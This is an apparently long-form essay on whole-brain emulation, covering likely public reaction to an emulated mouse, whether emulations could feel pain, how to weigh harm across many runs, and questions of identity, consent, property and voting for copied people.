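This accusation would fit the makers of an emulated mouse fairly well. They could build it without knowing whether it was conscious, and when their experiments ended, somebody would have to decide what to do with it. If a start-up had built it and then gone bankrupt, that decision could fall to its creditors. Gizmodo quotes Sandberg asking about human emulations, "And when should we pull the plug? Or would we store it indefinitely?"

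People who object to meddling with nature would be angry on the day of the announcement. People who care about abandonment might be charmed at first, then furious a year later when they learned that the laboratory had put the same emulated mouse through a painful experiment ten thousand times. A laboratory could do little about the objection to meddling except stop the work, but it could reduce the later anger by saying in advance who was responsible for the emulation and for how long.

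### Is revulsion a good guide?

The best-known defence of public revulsion was a response to the cloning of Dolly. Leon Kass, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago, published *The Wisdom of Repugnance* in the *New Republic* in June 1997 and in a law journal the next year. The essay lists what repels people about human cloning, including mass-produced lookalikes, women giving birth to copies of themselves, and "the Frankensteinian hubris to create human life" (Kass, 1998).

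He concedes that "revulsion is not an argument", but he thinks that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom that reason can't fully put into words. His examples include father-daughter incest and eating human flesh. Hardly anyone can fully explain the horror of these acts, he argues, and nobody thinks the horror is suspect for that reason. He concludes that widespread revulsion is evidence that something is wrong, and that the burden of proof is on those who dismiss it. As a blogger at Econlib (2009) noticed, this argument applies to much more than cloning.

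Kass's essay attacks the cloning of people, not sheep, and much of it is about sex, parenthood and family, which have nothing to do with an emulated mouse. But several of his objections would apply almost unchanged to an emulated person. He argues that cloning confuses identity, turns procreation into manufacture, and gives the makers despotic power over the people they make. He calls any first attempt to clone a person an unethical experiment, since nobody can presume the future child's consent. He also insists that human beings are more than "intellects and wills unfortunately imprisoned in our bodies", so someone who agrees with him would probably find a mind without a body worse than a clone.

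The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004), in *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, replies that most of the acts Kass cites harm somebody who hasn't consented, so people can explain why the acts are wrong without mentioning disgust. She adds that people have felt the same disgust at Jews, mixed-race couples and disabled people. Kass provides no way to tell good disgust from bad, and without one he would have to say that disgust was a good guide in those cases too, which would be monstrous.

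Nussbaum's objection is very hard to answer if revulsion is supposed to settle the question. Kass's defenders could instead make the more modest claim that strong revulsion is a reason to stop and look for an argument. That is sensible, but their case would then depend on finding one. Even if Nussbaum is right that disgust is a bad guide, people may still feel it and parliaments may act on it.

Nussbaum's account of disgust also helps in judging whether an emulation would disgust people. She draws on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, who had people sniff the same substance from two vials. They usually liked the smell when he told them it was cheese and found it repellent when he told them it was faeces. People also refused to eat sterilised cockroaches. Disgust therefore depends heavily on what people think a thing is, and proof that it is safe doesn't remove the disgust. By that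 reasoning, harmless software could still disgust people who thought of it as a stolen mind.

But Rozin also found that disgust is mainly a fear of contamination. It typically concerns things that might touch us or get inside us, like corpses, bodily waste and rotten food. A mouse on a screen has no smell and can't touch anybody. This may be partly why the readers in the Helsinki surveys felt so little disgust at a man who uploaded himself. The scan is more likely to disgust people, since it involves killing a mouse and slicing up its brain, but it probably won't get much attention in a press release.

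Nussbaum distinguishes disgust from indignation, which is anger at a wrong done to somebody. She thinks indignation can be a proper basis for law, because people can give one another reasons for it. Anger at a laboratory for tormenting an emulated mouse would be indignation. Indignation could lead to a ban, as disgust could, but a laboratory could do more to prevent indignation than disgust.

### Disputed steps and an animated body

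News of Dolly broke over a single weekend, whereas emulation has been arriving in pieces for years, some of them with dramatic names. The Science Museum's *The most complete map of a brain is unveiled today* reports that when the MICrONS team published its map of mouse cortex in April 2025, one of the researchers spoke of creating "digital twins of individual mice". The twins were simulations of visual neurons, which are far from emulations. They caused no public alarm, even though ten papers in the *Nature* journals accompanied them.

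Companies will probably call some of the coming partial models "uploads", and each announcement will make the next less surprising. A DNA test could settle most doubts about Dolly, but experts may argue for months over the first real emulation because they haven't agreed on how accurate a model must be to count as one.

An emulated mouse would also have no body to photograph, since it would exist as numbers in a rack of processors. Eon's video suggests that an animated body can partly make up for this. Even Zeleznikow-Johnston, who debunked the claim in *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, wrote that the video looked astounding at first glance.

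The best reason to doubt that an emulated mouse would have the same effect as Dolly seems to be that, to an ordinary viewer, it would look much like a cartoon or an AI video. People have been watching cartoon mice for about a century, and AI can now produce a realistic video of a mouse doing almost anything. Viewers would have to take a scientist's word that the emulation was different, whereas a reporter could walk up to Dolly and see that she was a sheep.

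Chatbots have accustomed people to machines that behave as if they had minds, and a virtual mouse sniffing round a cage may seem unimpressive beside a program that can discuss philosophy. This familiarity should weaken the reaction to a generic mouse more than the reaction to a copied person, because chatbots haven't accustomed anyone to the copying of a particular mind, which is closer to what disturbed people about Dolly.

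Some likely opponents might welcome an emulated mouse. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* mentions the suggestion that virtual laboratory animals could replace real ones. Animal welfare groups would find it hard to decide whether to oppose a mouse emulation if it could spare millions of living mice.

A shock may also have political effects that people don't expect. *After critical event W happens, they still won't believe you* argues that people use a dramatic event to promote policies that already have political support, and that the policy somebody hoped for may never be considered. What happened after Dolly partly fits this. The European Parliament had already opposed the cloning of human embryos twice before it demanded a worldwide ban. There seems to be no comparable campaign against emulation, so an uproar over an emulated mouse might mainly help people who already want limits on AI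 or on animal experiments.

### Has hostility to AI prepared the ground?

Someone who expects a strong reaction could reply that people already dislike AI and would extend that dislike to emulation. Support for a ban on sentient AI has grown in the AIMS survey, which is some evidence for this.

The 2023 essay on a moral backlash explains how such hostility could do damage without any new law. Moral disgust spreads by association, so once people saw AI research as evil, investors, suppliers and even landlords would avoid anyone connected with it. Emulation looks especially vulnerable because the field is tiny and a mouse emulation might depend on a single rich funder. The project could end if that funder withdrew for fear of being called Frankenstein.

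But people mostly dislike AI for reasons that don't apply to an emulated mouse. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* discusses three triggers at length: unemployment, sexual uses of AI, and violence. An emulated mouse wouldn't take anyone's job and couldn't fly an armed drone. Some people who fear AI because it seems alien might even prefer a machine copied from a brain.

Because of hostility to AI, there would still be campaigners, draft laws and politicians who already know the subject. That makes a political response to an emulated mouse more likely, but it is much weaker evidence that people would be revolted by the copying itself. Other news about AI could also draw attention away from the mouse, whereas Dolly had little competition from other stories about artificial life in 1997.

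### Test-tube babies and brains in dishes

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in 1978. Kass had warned several years earlier that making babies in laboratories would weaken the support that parenthood gives to marriage. By 1997 he was complaining that people had got used to IVF, quoting Dostoyevsky's "man gets used to everything". *Leon Kass, The Wisdom of Repugnance (1997)*, a set of university course notes on his essay, puts births from IVF and related techniques at more than 50,000 a year in the United States, or over 1% of all births.

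IVF probably became acceptable because it produced healthy children for couples who badly wanted them. Cloning never produced a child, few people wanted a cloned one, and opposition to human cloning has hardly changed. Some people, such as the dying, would want to be emulated, so opinion could shift as it did with IVF if the first emulated people seemed happy. An emulated mouse would not fulfil a wish like that, so to win acceptance it would need to produce something else that people value, such as a treatment for dementia.

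Getting used to one technology doesn't prevent alarm about the next, though. Nelkin and Lindee think earlier arguments over IVF and related techniques contributed to the reaction to Dolly.

Brain organoids, small lumps of human brain tissue grown from stem cells, are a closer comparison. In a related experiment in 2022, the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that human and mouse neurons in a dish had learned to play the video game Pong. The result made headlines around the world but seems to have led to no bans. Like an emulation, neurons in a dish have no face, and research on them has advanced in small steps.

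Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who works with organoid researchers, thinks the calm may not last. In Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026), he recalls that after Dolly the conversation went from one lamb to "armies of cloned warrior slaves", "kind of overnight". He points out that twenty organoids joined together could be about as big as a mouse's brain, and that nobody regulates organoids as such. He wants scientists to keep the public informed to avoid "disconcerting surprises".

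That advice applies to emulation too. Unlike Roslin, emulation researchers have published their plans and expected dates, but few people outside the field read them. Thornton found that awareness of mind uploading had hardly changed in recent years, so a sudden announcement could still surprise nearly everybody.

### Which announcement would cause the most trouble?

The table scores five possible announcements on features that helped make Dolly a trigger event. A 2 means the feature would be about as strong as it was for Dolly, a 1 means it would be weaker, and a 0 means it would be nearly absent. The scores are rough judgements and assume that the emulation is real.

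| Announcement | Makes copying a person seem near | Individual the public can see | Familiar stories | Hard for experts to dismiss | Human ban costs little | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Mouse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Monkey | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Generic human | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Named person | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

An emulated fly scores highest for expert acceptance because researchers can compare so much of the model with living flies. An emulated generic human scores lowest because surgeons couldn't switch thousands of neurons on and off in living people to check the model. There would also be no original person whose memories it should have, and sceptics might say it was only a chatbot.

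Politicians would find it easiest to ban human emulation after a mouse or a monkey had been emulated but before anyone could emulate a human. By the time someone did, companies might have invested tens of billions of dollars in the technology, and dying people might be demanding to be emulated.

The monkey's score may be too high, since the news of cloned monkeys in 2018 didn't turn Americans against animal cloning. If an emulated mouse had already made the technology familiar, an emulated monkey might change few minds, although animal rights campaigners would certainly object.

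An emulation of a named person would be the most disturbing, because the public could watch it talk to that person's husband or daughter. It would also affect people who never agreed to take part. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) notes that making a volunteer's whole inner life public would expose everyone close to them. Former spouses, for example, might object.

An emulation of a named person is therefore the most likely of the five to provoke a Frankenstein reaction, but it is probably decades away unless AI speeds up the work. Of the announcements that could plausibly come in the next twenty years, one of an emulated mouse is the most likely to provoke it. There is perhaps a little under a 50% chance that a well-tested emulated mouse would lead some national government or parliament to act within a year. The most likely action is a ban on emulating people, because it would be cheap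 and popular.

Someone could falsely claim to have uploaded a person much sooner. A company could train a chatbot on a dead man's letters, add some data from a scan of his brain, and call the result an upload. Experts would object, but his family might believe it, and Greely thinks that public worries matter even when they are unfounded. The false upload would lack expert support but have the other features that make the emulation of a named person so disturbing.

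The first accurate emulation of a zebrafish will probably come before that of a mouse, so it will be a useful early test of public reaction. If a parliament holds hearings about the emulated fish, a strong reaction to an emulated mouse would become much more likely. If nobody outside neuroscience cares, that would be only weak evidence that people would ignore the mouse, since indifference to cloned tadpoles did not predict the reaction to Dolly.

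Researchers could get better evidence, and sooner, by showing people a realistic news report about an emulated mouse. If most readers were disgusted, and still wanted a ban after learning that the mouse felt no pain and the work was safe, the case for expecting a Frankenstein reaction would be much stronger. If their objections disappeared after they learned those facts, the public's concern would be harm, and scientists would have a better chance of easing it.

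## Could an emulated animal or person suffer?

The first emulated mammals will probably be mice, and their makers will run them many times, making changes after each run to fix what went wrong. Many of the early versions will be damaged. If the scan missed a region or the modellers guessed a chemical's effects wrongly, the emulation might have constant seizures. Or it might be in pain but unable to squeal because the connection to its muscles doesn't work, and its makers would notice only a poor test score.

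The philosopher Thomas Metzinger compared the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists had engineered to have mental deficits. He added that nobody would represent such machines on an ethics committee, as Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports. Zanichelli and colleagues left ethics and consciousness out of their report on the field because it was a technical document.

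All this matters mainly if an emulation can feel. If it can, it has moral status, meaning its interests count for their own sake.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The main reason to think an emulation could have feelings is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. According to functionalists, pain is whatever state results from injury and makes an animal cry out, guard the wound and avoid the same danger later. On this view, chips could produce that state as well as cells do, so an accurate emulation of a mouse would feel pain whenever the mouse would.

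The philosopher David Chalmers defends a view of this kind with a thought experiment. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, starts by assuming that he is wrong:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a man's brain, with the same pattern of causes and effects, would feel nothing.
2. Surgeons replace one of the man's neurons with a chip that responds to every input just as the neuron did. They go on replacing neurons until none are left.
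3. The man's behaviour never changes, because every part still does its job.
4. He has normal experiences at the start and none at the end, so his experience must either stop suddenly or fade.
5. If it stops suddenly, then replacing a single neuron can switch off a whole field of experience, and putting the neuron back can restore it. No known fundamental law of nature has jumps like that.
6. If it fades, there is a stage at which the man sits at a basketball game, admiring the players' bright red and yellow uniforms, but sees only a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels a mild twinge. He is perfectly rational, yet he is wrong about everything he is experiencing.
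7. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the silicon copy probably feels what the man felt.

Chalmers says this is an argument about plausibility, not a proof. A sceptic can answer that the man's circuits produce his words whatever he feels, so his words would stay the same even as the feeling faded. That position is consistent, but the sceptic then has to explain why people's reports of their own feelings are normally right.

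The second step is also open to doubt, because neurons do more than pass on spikes. They release many chemicals, respond to hormones and change shape. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if only cells can be conscious, because perhaps no other material can do everything that cells do.

Software avoids part of this problem, since a program can calculate the effect of any chemical that somebody has measured. But it raises another problem, because a neuron emulated on ordinary processors is a set of numbers in memory, not a physical object connected to its neighbours like each chip in the thought experiment.

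### A simulated storm

The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, so nobody should expect a simulation of a brain to produce a mind.

Comparing an emulated brain to a simulated storm shows that the emulation can't feel only if feeling is like wetness. A simulated storm leaves the desk dry because being wet requires water, but a simulated pocket calculator really does add, because adding depends only on how the parts are organised. The comparison doesn't establish whether feeling is more like wetness or adding.

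*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) answers the objection while accepting that many simulations would feel nothing. For example, a gigantic table listing the right response to every possible series of inputs would behave exactly like a mouse, but its insides would be nothing like a mouse's brain. For a simulation to feel anything, Kanai and Ma require the machine's own parts to affect one another as the brain's parts do, even when an experimenter interferes with them. This requirement is close to the distinction between simulation and emulation, and to the test of silencing the same neuron in a mouse and its model.

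They conclude that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, then any machine with that organisation is conscious. Anyone who disagrees should explain what such a machine lacks.

### Does the hardware decide?

Under integrated information theory, whether an emulation is conscious depends on the physical machine running it, not on the program. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, start from features that they think every experience has, such as unity. A person sees a whole scene, not separate left and right halves. They then ask what a physical system needs to have such features, and conclude that its parts must influence one another so thoroughly that the whole does more than the parts could do separately. The measure of this is called "integrated information".

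Ordinary computers score very low on this measure. A neuron in a brain acts directly on thousands of others. A processor fetches the numbers for one neuron, updates them, stores them and moves on to the next, so the numbers for two connected neurons never act on each other directly. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), another defence of the theory, argues that a computer would probably divide into many parts rather than form a single whole, whatever software it ran. Tononi and Koch conclude that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing".

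According to the theory, even a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical circuits were connected much like those of a natural brain. A laboratory could therefore spare its emulated mice any pain by choosing the right processors. Functionalists find it hard to believe the theory's implication that the same program could produce the same squeals on two machines but pain on only one.

Tononi and Koch's best evidence comes from the human cerebellum. It contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but people who lose most of it become clumsy without reporting any loss of consciousness. This is good evidence that the number of neurons doesn't determine whether a brain is conscious, but it doesn't show that hardware matters more than function, because the cerebellum differs from the rest of the brain in both.

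### Does feeling require a living body?

Others believe that only living things can feel. Belrose (2026), a former AI researcher, points out in *AIs are not people* that people can copy, pause and reset a program, whereas an organism builds itself and can never return to an earlier state. Belrose is writing about AI in general, but the argument would also cover an emulated mouse, because a technician could restore it from a backup.

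It isn't clear why being copyable would prevent something from feeling. If a machine could duplicate a living mouse atom by atom, the original would presumably still feel pain. Belrose also warns that if software could have feelings, people might seem obliged to replace humanity with digital minds that are cheaper to run. However undesirable that would be, it isn't evidence that software can't feel.

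Other versions of the view are more specific. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum suggests that consciousness might arise from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms (cited in Chomanski, 2022, *Sims and Vulnerability*). The neuroscientist Anil Seth links consciousness to the way living bodies keep themselves alive, though he allows that some unusual hardware might support it. Every being known to be conscious is alive and also has a brain organised in a particular way, so the evidence fits these views and functionalism equally well.

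| View | Perfect mouse emulation on ordinary processors | The same mouse on chips with a physical circuit for each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Feels what the mouse would feel | Feels the same |
| Searle | Feels nothing just by running the program | Feels only if the chips share the relevant physical powers of a brain |
| Integrated information theory | Feels next to nothing | Probably feels much as the mouse would |
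| Only living things feel | Feels nothing | Feels nothing, though Seth leaves some room for doubt |

A perfect mouse emulation would squeal and run away whether or not it felt pain, so watching its behavior can't tell us whether it does. Kanai and Ma have a good answer to Searle, but the other disagreements remain unresolved. A reasonable person could put the chance that the emulation feels pain at 5% or at well over 50%.

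The virtual flies of 2026 are an easier case, because all these views suggest that they felt nothing. They ran on ordinary computers and were not alive. Chalmers's functionalist argument requires a model detailed enough to reproduce everything a fly can do, and these models fell far short of that. A signal that would accompany pain in a complete brain need not hurt in a crude model, so the dopamine signal that the Doom fly received when it took damage does not show that it felt pain. It is also uncertain whether living flies feel pain. Mineault is therefore very probably right that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

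### Sandberg's rule

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, became interested in the problem one evening when he turned off his computer and realised that he was deleting a neural network. He told Live Science he had decided that the network was simpler than the bacteria he was treading on, but that a sufficiently complex one might be worth caring about.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes that emulations "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence" (quoted in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*). He imagines putting on virtual reality gloves, reaching into a simulated cage and pinching an emulated rat's tail. Under his proposal, rules that forbid doing this to a living rat without good reason should also forbid doing it to the emulation.

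Sandberg expects people to keep disagreeing about whether software can suffer, with no easy way to prove who is right. He doesn't claim to know that it can, but he thinks it is safer to treat emulations kindly. Cruelty to an emulation that feels could cause a great deal of suffering, which is worse than wasting some effort on kindness to one that doesn't.

Sandberg's rule gives an emulation only as much protection as the original animal. Emulated worms and flies would get very little, because even strict laboratories face few restrictions on invertebrate experiments. The rule also allows for evidence that an emulation feels nothing. Sandberg told Ars Technica that electrical activity unlike the real animal's would suggest the emulation was not close to the original. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would suggest it was probably unconscious, though he found that case more worrying.

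This evidence could exempt a crude model from Sandberg's rule, but not an accurate one. If Searle or Tononi and Koch are right, an accurate emulation of a mouse feels little or nothing, even though its activity looks exactly like a mouse's. Under the rule, laboratories would still have to treat it as they would a mouse.

Sandberg also suggests that programmers could give emulated animals virtual painkillers, which would block the signals that correspond to pain, or leave out the pain system. He thinks virtual painkillers could work far better than real ones. Laboratories might also have to make the virtual surroundings more interesting, and decide when it would be kinder to end an emulation's life.

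These measures would help, but a mouse without pain can still be frightened, thirsty or bored. It also won't behave like a normal mouse, which could spoil the experiment. And programmers can block pain only if they know which activity produces it, and people can build an emulation without understanding how it works. In a damaged emulation, the distress might come from somewhere unexpected.

### The cost of protecting models that feel nothing

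One objection to Sandberg's rule is that it would burden research on software that feels nothing. A team working on dementia might need an ethics committee's permission to debug its model, and patients would wait longer for treatments. If only living things can feel, this delay would not benefit emulated mice.

Supporters of the rule reply that most of the precautions would take little extra work. Once programmers found a way to block pain, they could reuse it in every later run, and a committee could approve a whole series of similar experiments at once. Scientists already follow welfare rules for living animals, even though they can't prove what those animals feel. The rule would also exempt nearly all of today's brain models, because they are so unlike real brains.

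This is a good reply for experiments in which pain is only a side effect. It is much weaker for research on pain, fear or depression, where distress is the subject of the study. A laboratory would have to weigh the possible suffering in those experiments against the benefits.

Existing law might not protect an emulated mouse even if legislators extended it to software. Chomanski points out that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most. He suggests allowing people to sue on behalf of mistreated emulations. Metzinger would go further and ban research on artificial consciousness.

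### Ten thousand runs of one experiment

Suppose a laboratory wants to run a painful ten-minute experiment 10,000 times on a mouse emulation. It puts the chance that the emulation feels pain at 5%. If it does, each run hurts as much as the same experiment would hurt a living mouse. The expected harm is

*0.05 × 10,000 = 500*

painful experiments on living mice. The 20 or so processors that Schons thinks a mouse emulation needs could do all the runs in about ten weeks at normal speed.

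The expected harm depends as much on how many times an emulation is run as on the probability that it can suffer. The table expresses this harm as an equivalent number of experiments on living mice.

| Chance that the emulation feels pain | 20 runs | 10,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 500 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.002 | 1 | 100 |

If the laboratory would otherwise have used 40 living mice, then at 5% the emulation is expected to cause less suffering for up to 800 runs and more after that. Virtual painkillers that removed 90% of the pain would raise the limit to 8,000 runs.

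The figure of 500 is an average of two possible outcomes. Either the emulation feels nothing and the harm is zero, or it feels pain and the laboratory has carried out 10,000 painful experiments. Someone who especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes would therefore be more cautious than someone who relies on the average.

If the laboratory runs exactly the same program with the same inputs 10,000 times, some philosophers would say that the 10,000 identical experiences are 10,000 times as bad as one. Others would say that there is only one experience, which would reduce the expected harm from 500 to 0.05. Researchers learn nothing from repeating an identical run, so in practice they would vary the dose or the surroundings, and most of the runs would count separately on either view.

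The 5% is an assumption, and nobody knows how to measure the true figure. With enough copies, even a one-in-a-million chance that they can feel could outweigh almost any benefit, which seems to give a wild guess far too much influence. One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. That is reasonable for a pocket calculator but hard to justify for a detailed copy of a mouse's brain.

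### Would emulations spare laboratory animals?

Supporters of emulation hope it will replace many animal experiments. A member of OpenWorm, a project to simulate the roundworm, told Harvard Political Review's *Minds that May Matter* that the closer the model came to the real worm, the more it could serve as a "virtual research animal". A laboratory could in principle use one scanned mouse in any number of experiments, restoring it to its original condition after each one.

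But researchers must first experiment on living animals to build an accurate emulation, as Sandberg admits. They would have to record activity in many mice, kill some to map their brains, and compare each version of the model with living mice. "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses," he says in Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*.

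Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how many animals it would take to build an emulation. If it took 50,000 mice and the emulation then spared 100,000 a year, it would make up for the deaths in six months. But the mice would die first, and the emulation might never spare any. It would mostly replace animals in research on the brain and behaviour, because a brain emulation can't be used to test whether a drug damages the liver.

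The benefit also depends on whether emulations can suffer. If there is a 5% chance that they can, and laboratories replace each experiment on a living mouse with one emulated run, the expected suffering falls by 95%. But emulated runs are cheap, and if laboratories carry out more than 20 for each experiment they replace, the expected suffering rises.

Pain research is especially awkward for functionalists because, on their view, an emulation that responds to pain accurately enough to replace a mouse is probably accurate enough to suffer like one. But if Tononi and Koch are right, scientists could replace the mouse with an emulation on ordinary processors and cause almost no suffering. The case for using emulation to spare animals is therefore strongest if functionalism is false.

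### Emulated people

An emulated person could say whether they were in pain. Sandberg told Live Science that philosophers would start to get relevant information once they could ask a human emulation, "Do you feel conscious? And are you in pain?"

The answers might settle less than he hopes. An accurate emulation would say yes for the same internal reasons the original person would, whether or not it felt anything. In the first step of Chalmers's argument, even the silicon copy that feels nothing would insist it was conscious. If an emulation said no, that would be more surprising, but it might only mean the copy was inaccurate. Still, few people could comfortably ignore an emulation that begged them to stop, and Sandberg thinks they should assume it means what it says.

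Neglect could be much worse for an emulation that runs faster than a living brain. Ars Technica mentions emulations running a million times faster, which is far beyond any hardware now available. Even at a hundred times normal speed, an emulation left alone in an empty virtual room for a weekend would experience more than six months of solitude.

Early human emulations could also be damaged, as early mouse emulations would be. Sandberg argues that nobody should switch off a damaged emulation if doctors must not let a living person with the same condition die. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his warning that this could leave "a large number of emulation 'patients'" who need expensive care and have no realistic chance of a cure.

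Unlike a patient in hospital, an emulation can be paused. Its makers could save it to a disk, where it would feel nothing, and restart it once somebody had learned how to repair the damage. That would be kinder than leaving it to suffer, and it might be better than deleting it. But somebody would have to keep paying for the storage and remember that the emulation was there.

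## Would a copied person be the same person, and who would control the copies?

Ruth, a 61-year-old contract lawyer, is dying. She chooses to have her brain preserved under anaesthetic, as Nectome once proposed, and then scanned. The procedure kills her. Ten years later, a company starts an emulation from the scan. A month after that, it starts a second one from the same file. Each remembers Ruth's life up to the anaesthetic, and each asks to see her husband, Martin.

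Suppose both emulations are accurate and can feel. They resemble Ruth in every way Martin could test, but so would a perfect identical twin. It is harder to say whether either of them is the same person as Ruth, in the way that an adult is the same person as the child in her old class photograph. This question arises only for an individual emulation, because a generic one has no earlier life to continue.

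### Four answers for Ruth

On bodily views, a person is a living organism, or a living brain, and lasts only as long as it does, so Ruth ceased to exist when she was scanned. Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, argue that an uploaded person would still need a real or simulated body, because so much of the brain deals with sensing and moving. On bodily views, a new body wouldn't make the upload Ruth, because it wouldn't be her body.

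On psychological views, a person continues to exist as long as her memories, beliefs and preferences continue in the right way. Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early 20th century hold some version of this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*. If the company had started only one copy, philosophers with this view could say that Ruth had woken up after ten years.

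A second copy makes it harder to defend the claim that a copy of Ruth is Ruth. If both copies are Ruth, they must also be the same person as each other, but one can be talking to Martin while the other is switched off. Oxford's Uehiro Centre compares copying to the splitting of an early embryo into identical twins, which happens in about one in 200 embryos. The twins can't both be the embryo, since they are two individuals.

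Some defenders of the psychological view add that a person survives only if she has a single successor. If so, Ruth was alive for a month and then ceased to exist when a technician started the second copy, although nothing had happened to the first. It is hard to believe that a person's life could depend on events in a computer she has no connection with.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that Ruth shouldn't care so much about identity. In his view, what matters is the chain of memories, intentions and character that connects her to her future, and it connects her to both copies. If the company were going to put one copy through terrible pain unless Ruth paid a large sum before her scan, then by his reasoning, she would have the same selfish reason to pay as if the pain were going to be hers.

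If a person is a soul, a brain scan can't show whether a copy is the same person, because it measures only matter. A soul without parts can't divide, so at most one copy could have the original person's soul, and no test would show which.

| View | What it tells Ruth before the scan | What it tells her family | What it tells the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | The scan will kill her | She is dead | They never met Martin before they woke |
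| Psychological continuity | She survives if there is only one copy | She is back, until the second copy starts | Neither has a better claim than the other |
| Parfit | She keeps what matters, twice over | Which one is "really" Ruth is unimportant | Both have reason to care about her plans and promises |
| Soul | It depends where her soul goes | She may be somewhere else entirely | They can't find out by looking inward |

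### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers's neuron-by-neuron argument was about whether a copy could feel. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he also gives one argument that the copy would be the same person and one that it would not.

In one thought experiment, a scanner copies a man called Dave without harming his brain. BioDave walks out of the laboratory, and DigiDave runs on a computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his friends and possessions. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the brain survives, it is hard to see why destroying the brain would turn him into Dave.

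In the second case, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with a circuit that does the same job. Losing 1% doesn't end Dave, so he is still there after 100 months, with none of his original brain left. The surgeons could also finish in hours, minutes or seconds. There seems to be no speed at which the procedure starts to kill him, and at the limit they replace the whole brain at once, which is much like what happened to Ruth.

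The two arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate to have one, and he is much more confident that they would survive gradual replacement. Other philosophers are divided. He cites a 2009 survey that asked them about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a duplicate elsewhere from new matter, which 38% called survival and 31% called death. When a broader group of philosophers answered in 2020, 35% said survival and 40% said death.

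The strongest objection to the second argument targets its last step. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends gradual uploading by appealing to immanent causation, roughly the idea that a thing's earlier states cause its own later states. While the surgeons work on Dave, his brain keeps running, and each of its states causes the next. Ruth's brain produced a file, which engineers used to build something else. Chalmers himself thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose owners replace its planks one at a time is still the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch arguably isn't.

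Wiley and Koene (2015) argue that the two methods are equivalent for identity. A mixed case gives them some support. The surgeons could store each 1% of Dave's brain as a file overnight and build the circuit from the file the next day. Most people would probably still call him Dave, even though every part of his brain would have passed through a file, as Ruth's did. But the rest of Dave's brain kept running while each part was stored, whereas Ruth's stopped entirely, so her survival is less certain than his. She would be wise to agree to the scan only if she would still want it assuming it kills her, which is easier to accept if she is dying than if she is healthy.

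### Consent for somebody who doesn't exist yet

Ruth can consent to the scan much as a patient consents to dangerous surgery. She can't consent for her copies in the ordinary sense, since they don't exist yet. Parents are in the same position with their children, but Ruth knows far more about what her copies will want, because they will start with her opinions. She could use the test that the economist Hanson (1994) describes in *If Uploads Come First* and ask whether the copy would consider its life worth living.

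That test works only for a future she can foresee. Ruth may have imagined waking up to see Martin, while the company wants a lawyer who is always at work. A copy will remember agreeing, but it can change its mind, and it would be unfair to hold it to an agreement signed before it existed. A good consent form would therefore limit how many copies anyone can run and for what purpose, and let each copy shut itself down. It might also let existing copies veto new ones. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects emulations with such a veto to feel more strongly that their existence is their own.

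Ruth would also be accepting the risk of failure for somebody else. Hanson predicts that emulations with errors in details such as hormones would probably go mad or attempt suicide. He thinks many of the first people emulated could be those already frozen after death, if it is easier to get legal permission to experiment on their brains. He suggests that people who want this leave explicit permission.

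The makers of a generic human emulation would need consent from many donors. Each could agree to the use of their own tissue or recordings, but none would know what the resulting person would want.

### Houses, votes and crimes

Martin inherited Ruth's house when she died. If a court later decides that a copy is Ruth, she never died, and she might want it back. If there were two copies, the court would have to divide the house between them or choose one. It would be simpler for the law to treat copies as new people, whatever philosophers decide, and let Ruth provide for them in her will. In one of Hanson's examples, the original similarly keeps her job, spouse and unique possessions, and the copy starts from scratch. This arrangement would be fair to people who had agreed to it, but hard on a copy who remembered paying the mortgage for 25 years.

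If every copy could vote, a party could win a close election by copying its supporters just before the vote. Giving all of a person's copies one vote between them would prevent this, but two copies who had lived apart for 30 years might want to vote differently. Hanson thinks it would be feasible to weight each emulation's vote by how fast it runs. Running an emulation twice as fast costs about twice as much, so nobody would gain votes by replacing one emulation with two that run at half the speed. But this system would give the most votes to whoever could pay for the most hardware.

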